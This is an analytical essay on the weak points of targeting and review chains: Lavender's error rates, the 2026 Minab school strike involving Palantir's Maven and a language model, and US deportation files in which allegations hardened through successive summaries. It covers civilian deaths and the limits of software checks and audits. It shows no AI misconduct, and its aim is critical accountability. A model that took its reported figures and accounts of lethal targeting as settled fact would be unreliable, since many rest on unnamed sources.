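If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it. This illustrative figure assumes that the hand-checked sample was typical of the whole list, that the error rate stayed the same as the list grew, and that the checkers counted as errors everyone the law would count as a civilian. The figure is for people listed, not people killed, and the IDF denies that any such kill list existed.

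The size of the sample matters least. If the staff checked 300 names and found 10% wrong, the true error rate was probably between about 7% and 13%, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people were wrongly listed.

The moving threshold could matter much more. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sample came from a list of 20,000 names, of which 2,000 were wrong. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, and 30% of these, or 5,100, are wrong. The list now has 7,100 errors, a rate of 19%, but officers still remember the system as 90% accurate. An error rate should normally rise when the threshold drops, so an army would have to repeat the check after every change.

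Another weakness of the hand check is that it tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and ministries. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers took the same view as the trainers, they would have marked a policeman as a correct result rather than an error.

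If 10% of the names on the list were errors, the system wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. The error rate is much lower when measured against Gaza's population of about 2.3 million, at about one non-militant in 600. An engineer could truthfully report that rate, which sounds far more reassuring than one name in ten.

Checking that each person listed was male would not have changed much. If two of the 10 wrong entries in every 100 names were women, the check would remove those two and leave 8 errors among 98 names. Across the whole list, it would remove 740 people and leave 2,960 who did not belong there. The hand check of several hundred names was probably more useful than all the 20-second checks together, but it could only estimate how many names were wrong, not identify which ones.

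### Did officers only rubber-stamp the list?

In Abraham's report, the widely cited figure of 20 seconds is one officer's description of his own work. A later +972 Magazine article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes it to "intelligence officers" in general.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people and found that vetting a recommended target could take from three minutes to five hours. One person told the Post that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, and a soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's investigation to argue that the reports of decisions within seconds were likely incorrect, but the investigation supports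 only the weaker claim that practice varied enormously. Elliott also cites Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, who says that lawyers and commanders further along the process sometimes reject a machine's proposals and send them back.

Elliott tries to test the claim with public figures. The air force announced 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would leave each of them about 17 minutes per target. A former military lawyer replied that lawyers need not review every target file, and that unnamed sources deserve more caution than Elliott showed. Those 100 hours also ended more than a week before the army reportedly approved the use of Lavender's lists, so the figures are evidence of haste in general but only weak evidence of how officers treated Lavender.

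Vetting 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work, and vetting them for an hour each takes 37,000 hours. The Washington Post puts the staff of the army's target centre at about 300 soldiers. If they had all done nothing else, spending an hour on each name would have taken each soldier about ten 12-hour shifts. That would have been a burden for an army at war, but it could have spread the work over months or checked fewer names.

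B. said that he handled dozens of names a day. Fifty names at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes, so he had time for longer checks unless other duties filled the rest of his day. Another officer told Abraham that the checks were short because, with a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The officer accepted that some strikes would hit the wrong people.

So "rubber stamp" is probably accurate for some units at some times, and for the least important names, but too strong for the process as a whole. Where it is accurate, officers may have trusted the machine too much, which would be automation bias. B. said that they dropped their early checks once the system was mostly "getting it right", and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Or officers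 may have been doing what the army told them to do. Abraham's sources said that they were essentially asked to treat Lavender's output as an order.

### An experiment with 2,015 Israeli soldiers

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the first of these explanations in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to the results in *AI for Military Support* (August 2026).

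The soldiers were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when many civilians were likely to die. Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) adds that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that they are a single study with clear limitations.

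When the researchers gave soldiers more detailed information, the soldiers were no longer more sceptical of machine advice than of human advice. The researchers present this as a gain in their abstract, because soldiers also considered the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully. But treating a machine's advice like a human's is an improvement only if the machine is right as often. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the added detail consisted of three points of source data for each strike. The researchers chose these details, but a working system would probably choose its own, and it could then overcome a soldier's scepticism with selective evidence.

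Other recent studies suggest that soldiers do not simply defer to machines. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries. The Australian Army Research Centre put people through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and concluded that users may sometimes place no trust in an AI tool's data.

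The officers' account of Lavender may still be true. The Israeli experiment compared machine advice with human advice. A soldier who approved 70% of the machine's bad proposals and 80% of a human's would show algorithm aversion but still approve most of the bad proposals. The experiment also measured soldiers' own willingness to approve, which an army can override by telling them that a high score is good enough. The experiment therefore makes the second explanation more likely wherever officers did rubber-stamp names. Scepticism training would do little to change the decisions of an officer whose instructions require only a check that the target is male.

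### What the law asks of the approver

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything "feasible" to verify the target. Israel has not joined the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be part of customary law too, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

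Wolf uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration, without assuming they are accurate, and divides this kind of targeting into stages. First, someone decides which class of people are lawful targets, such as all members of an armed group's military wing. Someone then chooses a method for sorting people into that class and the features to sort them by. The next stages are sorting people, then identifying and locating each person. Wolf argues that precautions must apply at every stage, and that some necessary precautions are outside the human operator's control.

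B. came near the end of the process, after other people had decided to train the system on ministry employees, treat phone habits as a sign of membership, and lower the threshold on slow days. Even a conscientious officer with an hour for each name could have corrected only the errors visible in individual cases.

How much the law requires depends on what counts as "feasible". One of Abraham's sources argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every target. This may well be true for an officer with a long list and superiors shouting for more targets. But the duty also falls on those who plan attacks, who decide how many people review names and how long each review may take. On that reading, the planners cannot use a 20-second limit as an excuse if they set it themselves.

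An army short of reviewers can also choose to attack fewer people. As Shereshevsky notes, the laws of war permit armies to attack enemy fighters but do not require them to attack every lawful target. Armies used to attack fewer targets partly because they could find only so many, perhaps a hundred a year. A system that proposes fifty a day removes that limit. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they must either leave most of the names waiting or give each one less attention.

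Under the IDF's own rules, the operational commander decides whether to strike, so the commander has at least as clear a duty to verify as the analyst. A commander can reasonably rely on an analyst's examination only after learning what it covered. Former officials told the Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from a human source or an algorithm. Commanders who received such reports could not tell whether a name had received five hours of an analyst's work or a 20-second check.

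## The Minab school strike: contrary evidence that never reached the target file

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The main US targeting database still listed the building as part of the Revolutionary Guards' naval base next door, although it had been a separate, working school for years. An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a software tool that had no link to the database, and the note never reached the people who approved the strike.

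According to the officers, the army told reviewers that they did not need to check what Lavender's scores were based on. At Minab, the target went through several stages of review, but the reviewers all appear to have started from the same wrong record. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and described many small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

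Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The highest comes from Iranian state media, which Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites as reporting 168 children and 14 adults. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites state media as giving 168 as the total, so somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of children. In March, Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more. A journalist objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that every figure came from the Iranian government. Since then Airwars, a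 research group in London, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and estimated the total at between 157 and 168. That range is probably the most reliable, because it starts from named people.

### What the record contained

The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to trace the building's conversion into a school. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up separating it from the base. The watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls turned blue and pink. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and rows for school assembly. Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* notes that the school had a website and that online maps labelled it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

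The 2019 note shows that at least one person in American intelligence had also seen the change. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database, according to press reports cited in a July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026).

This lapse was not unusual. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a central database, MIDB, that dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

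The Decoder also relays a New York Times report that the imagery used for the Minab target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground was already there, and even the old picture would have shown a school. In that case, either nobody examined it closely or those who did were looking for a base and found the one next door. An officer who asked whether the Revolutionary Guards had a naval facility on that block would have found plenty of true evidence that they did. The mistake concerned one building, and the only evidence of that building's current use was outside the file.

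### The warning that commanders did receive

Commanders received a warning about the age of the data, but it did not mention a school. The military's target-development platform displayed alerts that information on Iranian sites was years old and needed rechecking, according to a CNN report summarised by Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, relaying the same report in *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a site with such an alert needed a senior officer's approval to join the strike list. Senior commanders went ahead, which two of CNN's sources attributed to "expediency".

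Such an alert is easy to dismiss when it appears on much of the target list. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carry it and 10 of those 400 are no longer military. A commander who approves all 400 is right 390 times and can't tell from the alert which 10 are wrong. The analyst's note was much more valuable because it concerned a single site. Still, someone should have checked the flagged sites. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 400, with a recent satellite image and an internet search, would take 100 hours, or one 10-hour day for ten analysts. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

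Analysts had updated their information on mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites like the Minab compound until last. That order makes sense for protecting American forces, since missile launchers can move. It is less suited to protecting civilians, because a fixed building can change hands without anyone noticing.

### A thousand targets and one civilian-harm officer

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff officers used to take hours to list proposed targets and work out how each would serve an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes with the Maven Smart System, according to the Los Angeles Times. The New Indian Express reports that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, which left only days to assess and approve the targets. The hurry explains why nobody caught the error in February, but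 not why it had survived since at least 2019.

Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally have looked at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw something odd, they could ask for software that compares old and new images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who saw only the old information had little reason to ask. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, that tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone started it for these targets. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

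The Pentagon also had civilian-harm teams, which help verify that targets are military and list places not to strike, such as schools, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams. The one at Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of it reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed the lack of review partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory.

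The officials did not know whether a review would have saved the school. A former head of civilian-harm assessment told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was known to be out of date, so checking it might have turned up nothing. But these reviews also include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, which at least involves looking for schools.

### What Maven assembled and displayed

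The Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir, combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and other intelligence on one map. Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around possible targets in live video. A user can pick a target, compare the weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. Language models let users ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

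Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven replaced "eight or nine systems" with a single display (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). This could have helped in the Minab case, because the analyst's note might have appeared on the map next to the building if somebody had connected the analyst's tool to Maven.

A display with 179 sources can also make a target look better supported than it is. Most feeds have no bearing on whether a particular building is a school. A feed that tracks friendly ships or picks up radio traffic from the base next door could be accurate but irrelevant. The public accounts trace the building's classification to a single source, a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) target code that Centcom officers used to create the coordinates. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* suggests that if Maven took in such codes without verifying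 them, it may have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence".

### The dispute over the software's role

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered a common human one. Albergotti's sources also blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti argued that an AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it could have compared the images or searched the internet.

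The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September emphasized AI's role more. They said some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why anyone expected this. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

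These accounts are compatible, since some people could have let the data go stale while others counted on software to notice. The evidence for stale data is much stronger because anyone can compare the satellite images with the reported classification. The claim of overreliance depends on unnamed officials describing what their colleagues expected, and a military command under investigation has a reason to share the blame with a supplier. The claim is also hard to reconcile with CNN's report. If commanders set aside alerts about old data, the lack of a flag was not the main problem, at least for them. It is unclear whether those alerts appeared in Maven or in another system.

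Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was running inside Maven at the time, but accounts of its work vary widely. The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Albergotti described it as scanning and summarising documents. Military Times reported that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, and The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these reports establishes what, if anything, it did with the Minab site. If it summarised the file or ranked the target, it was working from a record that wrongly called the site a Revolutionary Guard facility.

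Nobody has shown that an AI hid the school. Of the three causes that can produce the same misleading file, bad source data fits Minab best. A conscientious staff officer using no software would probably have prepared the same file from the same database. The possibility that the building was a school was lost before any commander considered the target. This resembles Talbert's triage trap, except that poor record-keeping was enough to cause the loss. Any proposer that relies on one source for a fact will leave out whatever that source lacks, whether or not it aims to get the strike approved.

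### What the Pentagon has published

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. It has disclosed little more than that the investigation exists. In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Centcom, the command that carried out the strike, would lead it, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". The general submitted a report to Centcom in April, and Centcom has held it since. Cohen reports that only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders still bombing Iran could have learned from it.

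In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. According to Crust News, which relayed the story, the report blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. By comparison, after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

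After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always review all the imagery and intelligence on it, but as of early July nobody had asked them to do so for the Minab strike. A US official told CNN that the outside investigation was meant to replace this review, because agencies involved in the strike should not examine it. That concern is reasonable because the DIA supplied the wrong code, but the outside investigator's report then went to another organisation involved in the strike.

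In a September report, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot compare the target file with the records behind it, so they cannot tell exactly where the analyst's note was lost or what Maven displayed.

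### Why several reviewers can miss the same error

If two checks each miss 10% of the errors in target files, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1%. Out of 1,000 errors, the first check lets 100 through and the second catches 90 of those, leaving 10.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 errors each check misses come from one bad source that both checks use. Both checks miss all 80, because neither has any information that would reveal them. Each check also misses 20 of the other 920 errors, or 2.2%, but on average fewer than one of these gets past both. About 80 of the 1,000 errors therefore survive, or 8%, which is eight times as many as an official who assumed independence would expect.

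Adding reviewers does not help if they use the same source. American doctrine traditionally sends a target past intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. If these five each missed 10% of errors independently, one error in 100,000 would survive. With the shared source, 80 in 1,000 still do. A mediocre check that uses a different source does much better, provided that its own mistakes have nothing to do with the shared one:

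| Checks | Errors surviving, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Two, with unrelated misses | 10 |
| Two, with a shared bad source | 80 |
| Five, with the same shared source | 80 |
| Two with the shared source, plus a separate one that misses half of all errors | 40 |
| Two with the shared source, plus a separate one that misses 10% | 8 |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real proportions. But the pattern fits The New Indian Express's summary of what officials told Bloomberg, which was that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. Just Security similarly argues that lawyers who start from the DIA's classification cannot discover that it is wrong. Each approval may also have reassured the next reviewer, although it added no new evidence about the building.

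### Designing an independent evidence pipeline

An independent evidence pipeline for a target like Minab would need separate sources, a search for disqualifying facts, random audits, and a right for the authorizer to query raw records.

Two sources are separate if an error in one leaves the other unaffected. A new satellite photograph and the school's website are both separate from the DIA's code, but a second officer's rereading of that code is not, and neither is a report whose writer copied the site's description from the database. American doctrine already requires targeting officers to use current data from all sources rather than accept an inherited code, as Just Security explains, but each office can assume another has done it. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a Yugoslav arms agency. US military planners assumed that the CIA had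 verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people. A pipeline should therefore name the person who has to obtain the second source, and put the result in the file with its date.

Some targeting experts would like software to check every target against public services such as Google Maps. This would be cheap and would probably have flagged the school. But an enemy could exploit the check by labelling a missile depot as a clinic, so a civilian listing should put a target on hold until a person has investigated, rather than remove it permanently.

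Because a real Guard base stood on the same block as the school, people looking only for confirmation of the target would find one. Reviewers therefore need to look for reasons not to strike, by asking which buildings have their own street entrance, what has changed since the military classified the site, and who walks in at ten on a Saturday morning, which is a school day in Iran. They should log every search, even one that finds nothing, and report to someone other than the officer who needs the target list finished. The civilian-harm teams did something close to this, but a commander was free to leave them out.

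Someone also has to act on what the search finds. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon in July what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for reviewing the target afterwards. A good procedure would have attached the 2019 note to the site's coordinates in every connected system and kept the site off any strike list until a named person had resolved the concern. Alerts about old data could work the same way. A commander could still override an alert, but only for one target at a time and with a written reason, which takes longer than dismissing a whole batch.

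The authorizer's right to query raw records would let a commander see the latest image of a site, the original database entry, and the name of whoever last examined it. The answers have to come directly from the archive, because an assistant built into the targeting system would again be choosing and summarising the evidence. With 1,000 targets to approve, few commanders would make many queries, so the target file should include the most useful raw material by default. At Minab that would have been two dated photographs side by side, one from when the military classified the site and one from the month before the strike, along with every comment analysts had attached to the location.

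Random audits can catch errors that nobody suspects. A team receives the coordinates of randomly chosen targets and works out what is there without seeing the target files. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong. An audit of 50 would probably miss a given school, since it has a 5% chance of including any particular target. But it has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 20 errors, and an audit of 150 has a 96% chance. If an audit finds even one former barracks that now houses families, the planners should recheck every fixed site with an old record.

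Audits should continue after the strikes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. He thinks a military that skips this check cannot know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

All this takes people and time, and separate sources also raise false alarms. If a second source wrongly casts doubt on 5% of sound targets, about 50 targets on a list of 1,000 would go back for review. Reviewing them would be hard in the last two days before a war. But analysts can do much of the work on fixed sites years earlier, and the school in Minab could have been inspected from above for most of a decade.

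### Palantir's new checks

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They seem much like the search for disqualifying facts described above, and software can run such a search on every target in a list, which Centcom's one remaining civilian-harm officer could not do.

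Whether the new checks are independent depends mostly on what information they use. If they examine only the intelligence already filed under a target, they rely on the same source as the target file. They might then have found nothing to flag at Minab, where the record may have been consistent, with a military code, military coordinates and a base on the same block. If the checks also search new images, public maps and the tools where analysts leave their remarks, they could have found the school in more than one place. The public description, which refers to "underlying intelligence", does not make clear which information the checks use.

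Hiring another company to build the checker would not solve the problem by itself, because a rival's software that reads the DIA's database will repeat the DIA's mistakes. A Palantir tool that reads fresh imagery might catch them. The choice of maker still matters, because commanders value Maven for its speed and a checker that holds up many targets makes it slower. That gives Palantir a reason to keep the number of flags low. If it decides how strong a doubt must be before a user sees it, it can do so without concealing anything in particular. Palantir also has good reason to want to avoid another strike like Minab.

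The company's software may also be used earlier in the process, before the target list is drawn up. A former senior defense official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven. If so, the record, the proposal and the check could all run on one platform, and a fault such as a wrongly matched location could affect all three.

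Separate evidence can be put inside the proposer's software. The Pentagon's civilian protection centre says it built a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, which holds data on the civilian surroundings of a target. It says that in an army exercise this layer and an AI assistant cut the time to validate such information by 97%. If the centre controls the data and Palantir only displays it, the layer can count as a separate source. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, reply that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time is not the same as protecting civilians better. Data about civilians also goes out of date, and they note that the centre's staff fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025.

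The new checks could also make overreliance worse. Before the strike, some Centcom staff believed without good reason that Maven would flag stale intelligence. The checks give them a reason to believe it, so they may treat a target without a flag as cleared by the system. Commanders would need to know how much the tool misses before relying on it, and "some anomalies" gives no idea of that. The Pentagon could find out by mixing 100 former military sites that are now schools, clinics or flats into a practice list, without telling Palantir which they are, and counting how many the tool flags. A version that reads only the old records would probably flag very few.

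## The US student deportation cases: a chain of summaries

The analyst's note about the school in Minab never entered the target file. Information can also be lost after it enters a case. In March 2025, a US intelligence analyst wrote that, according to other people's reports, the researcher Badar Khan Suri spread Hamas propaganda. Nine days and three documents later, a government spokeswoman stated it as fact.

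The trial record in these cases describes the work of human analysts and officials. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned AI-assisted reviews of students' social media, but how officials used these reviews is not public. The cases still show what can happen when each official summarises the previous official's summary, a job that agencies could easily give to language models.

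The documents emerged in *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors and other academic groups against Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials. The Harvard Crimson reported that government lawyers argued that publishing them would reveal sensitive information and compromise government processes. The court released them in January 2026 at the request of The Intercept (2026) and other news organisations.

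### From 5,000 names to a signature

On 28 February 2025, Rubio sent US embassies and consulates a cable titled "Catch and Revoke". He told consular officers to monitor visa holders, including those already in the United States, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it.

In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, the trial judge, Young (2025), describes how the protesters' cases proceeded. In early March, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of the Department of Homeland Security that mostly fights criminal networks, told its intelligence office to look at student protesters. The office had to review more than 5,000 people listed by Canary Mission, a private group that says it documents people who promote hatred of the USA, Israel and Jews. The office took analysts off counterterrorism and other work to review the names.

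A case that went all the way produced four documents:

- A report of analysis, in which an HSI analyst collected material on the person.
- A referral letter to the State Department, signed by Andre Watson, the head of HSI's National Security Division.
- An action memo, in which State Department officials recommended a decision.
- A determination, in which Rubio declared the person deportable. If only a visa was at stake, John Armstrong, the department's top consular official, could revoke it himself.

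Rubio relied on a law that makes non-citizens deportable if the secretary of state reasonably believes their presence could seriously harm US foreign policy. When the case concerns lawful statements or associations, the secretary must personally determine that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. In a related case, the government could name only four uses of this power before 2025, all in the 1990s and none involving speech inside the country.

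Young found that Canary Mission supplied most of the leads and that analysts wrote about 100 to 200 reports on the protests. Analysts normally write a report on everyone they review, but this time, to save time, they wrote none on people who had not protested. An official who saw only the finished reports could not tell how often Canary Mission had listed someone who had not protested.

Other figures come only from the American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025), which cites officials' testimony. At least 75% of the leads came from Canary Mission. By June 2025, Watson had made more than 10 but fewer than 50 referrals, and had approved every package that reached him. Armstrong sent Rubio 15 to 20 action memos about protesters, and Rubio agreed to all of them, or all but one.

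The scope of Watson's checks is better evidence of how carefully he reviewed the reports than his high approval rate, because the analysts might have sent him only strong cases. According to the same filing, he made sure that each report was complete and readable, but did not assess whether the person's activities violated the president's executive orders, although he signed letters about some of these people stating that their activities did.

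### How an allegation became an assessment

Khan Suri, an Indian citizen, was a postdoctoral researcher at Georgetown University, though the referral letter called him a student. Young quotes all four documents in his case and the statement that followed his arrest.

| Document | Date (2025) | Wording about Khan Suri |
|---|---|---|
| Report of analysis | 10 March | "according to open source reporting", he "actively spreads Hamas propaganda" |
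| Referral letter | 14 March | "identified as" someone "actively supporting Hamas terrorism" |
| Action memo | 15 March | HSI's assessment, "to which we defer" |
| Determination | 15 March | the same assessment, again "to which we defer" |
| Public statement | 19 March | "actively spreading Hamas propaganda" |

The "open source reporting" included material from the Middle East Forum, a conservative think tank, and an Instagram post by someone who claimed to be affiliated with it. The analyst also listed articles and Instagram posts by Khan Suri, but wrote only that the posts "appear" to be pro-Palestinian. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, found that the report contained other people's descriptions of his posts but no records of the posts. Officials who read the report therefore could not judge for themselves whether he had written propaganda.

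In the letter Watson signed, "according to open source reporting" became "identified as", which leaves out who did the identifying. Watson also wrote that HSI was "concerned" that Khan Suri's family ties and activities "may undermine U.S. foreign policy by creating a hostile environment" for Jewish students. When Armstrong quoted this sentence in the action memo, he replaced "may undermine U.S. foreign policy by" with an ellipsis and changed "creating" to "[creates]", so that a concern about what might happen became an assessment of what was happening.

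Armstrong told Rubio in the memo that the State Department had found no further evidence of its own that Khan Suri had taken part in antisemitic conduct or intimidated Jewish students. He recommended deportation anyway, and elsewhere in the memo he referred to Khan Suri's "intimidation and incitement".

Rubio's determination repeats the phrase about intimidation and incitement, but the reasoning that Young quotes from it doesn't mention the fruitless search. Rubio addressed the determination to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose own department had made the accusation that the State Department now presented as its conclusion. Agents arrested Khan Suri two days later. The plaintiffs say the action memo came with the report and the letter attached, so Rubio could have traced the accusation to its source, but only by reading the attachments and comparing the wording.

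The most substantial item in the file was Khan Suri's family tie to his father-in-law, Ahmed Yousef, who had served in Gaza's Hamas-run government. According to The Hoya, Yousef left that post more than ten years ago and publicly criticized Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Neither fact appears in Young's account of the four documents, and Watson's letter described Yousef in the present tense as a senior adviser to Hamas.

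The plaintiffs argue that Watson's letters generally presented unverified claims by third parties as HSI's own findings. Young's quotations support this for Khan Suri, but the letters were less uniform than the plaintiffs suggest. In the letter about Mohsen Mahdawi, a student at Columbia University, Watson cited news articles for the main accusations and described him as only "reportedly" a member of one group. Rubio then left out the news articles and wrote that, according to information from HSI, Mahdawi had called for Israel's destruction.

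Accusations also became stronger when officials repeated them publicly. Watson's letter about Mahmoud Khalil, another Columbia protester, placed him at a protest "where Hamas fliers were distributed". The White House press secretary told reporters that Khalil had handed out the fliers himself, but Young found no evidence that he had.

### When the doubts reached the decision-maker

Better summaries alone would not have protected Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University. She had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper urging Tufts to sell its investments in companies with ties to Israel. Watson's letter connected her to a student group that the university had suspended, on the grounds that she and her co-authors had backed the same demands as the group.

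Stuart Wilson, who wrote the action memo, told Armstrong that HSI had provided no evidence that Öztürk had engaged in antisemitic activity or made public statements supporting a terrorist organisation. HSI also had not shown that she took part in the activities for which Tufts suspended the group. Wilson added that Armstrong could still revoke her visa at his discretion, and Armstrong did so that day.

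Young believed Armstrong's testimony that he had "thought long and hard" about the case. Armstrong said the main factors were her protests against Tufts' relationship with Israel and her associations, which he thought created a hostile environment and indicated support for a terrorist organisation. He was repeating HSI's accusation, although Wilson had just told him HSI had no evidence for it. According to the American Association of University Professors, Armstrong testified that he believed the organisation was Hamas, "but it might have been Hezbollah".

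The official revocation notice, quoted in ACLU of Vermont's *Fed. R. App. P. 28(j) Letter* (2026), gave the article as the reason, because it "found common cause" with a group that Tufts later banned temporarily. So the doubts reached the authorizer in plain words but did not change his decision. The law allowed him to revoke a visa at any time, with no minimum standard of evidence. As in the prosecutor model, someone else would have had to impose one.

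### Who decided that it was antisemitism?

Deciding whether a student's words are antisemitic or support terrorism takes judgment, and most of the officials in the chain assumed that somebody else had made that judgment.

Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office, testified that analysts look for signs of support for terrorism but do not judge whether an activity amounts to such support. According to testimony in the plaintiffs' filing, if Canary Mission called an article antisemitic, analysts confirmed that the student had written it but did not consider whether the description was fair. Hatch said the National Security Division made the first judgments. Watson, who headed that division, testified that he did not determine whether anyone's activities were antisemitic. When lawyers asked about the foreign policy assessments in his letters, he deferred to the report from Hatch's office.

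Armstrong relied solely on HSI's reports and letters when he recommended that Rubio declare Khalil and Mahdawi deportable. The law required Rubio to make the determination personally, but in Khan Suri's case he deferred to HSI. Each official could take the signatures already on the file as a sign that someone had checked. According to the plaintiffs, nine offices or individuals cleared the action memo on Mahdawi and Rubio signed it, all within about 24 hours of the referral. If the nine relied on the same report and letter, their approvals added almost no evidence, as with the approvals at Minab, where the reviewers shared one database.

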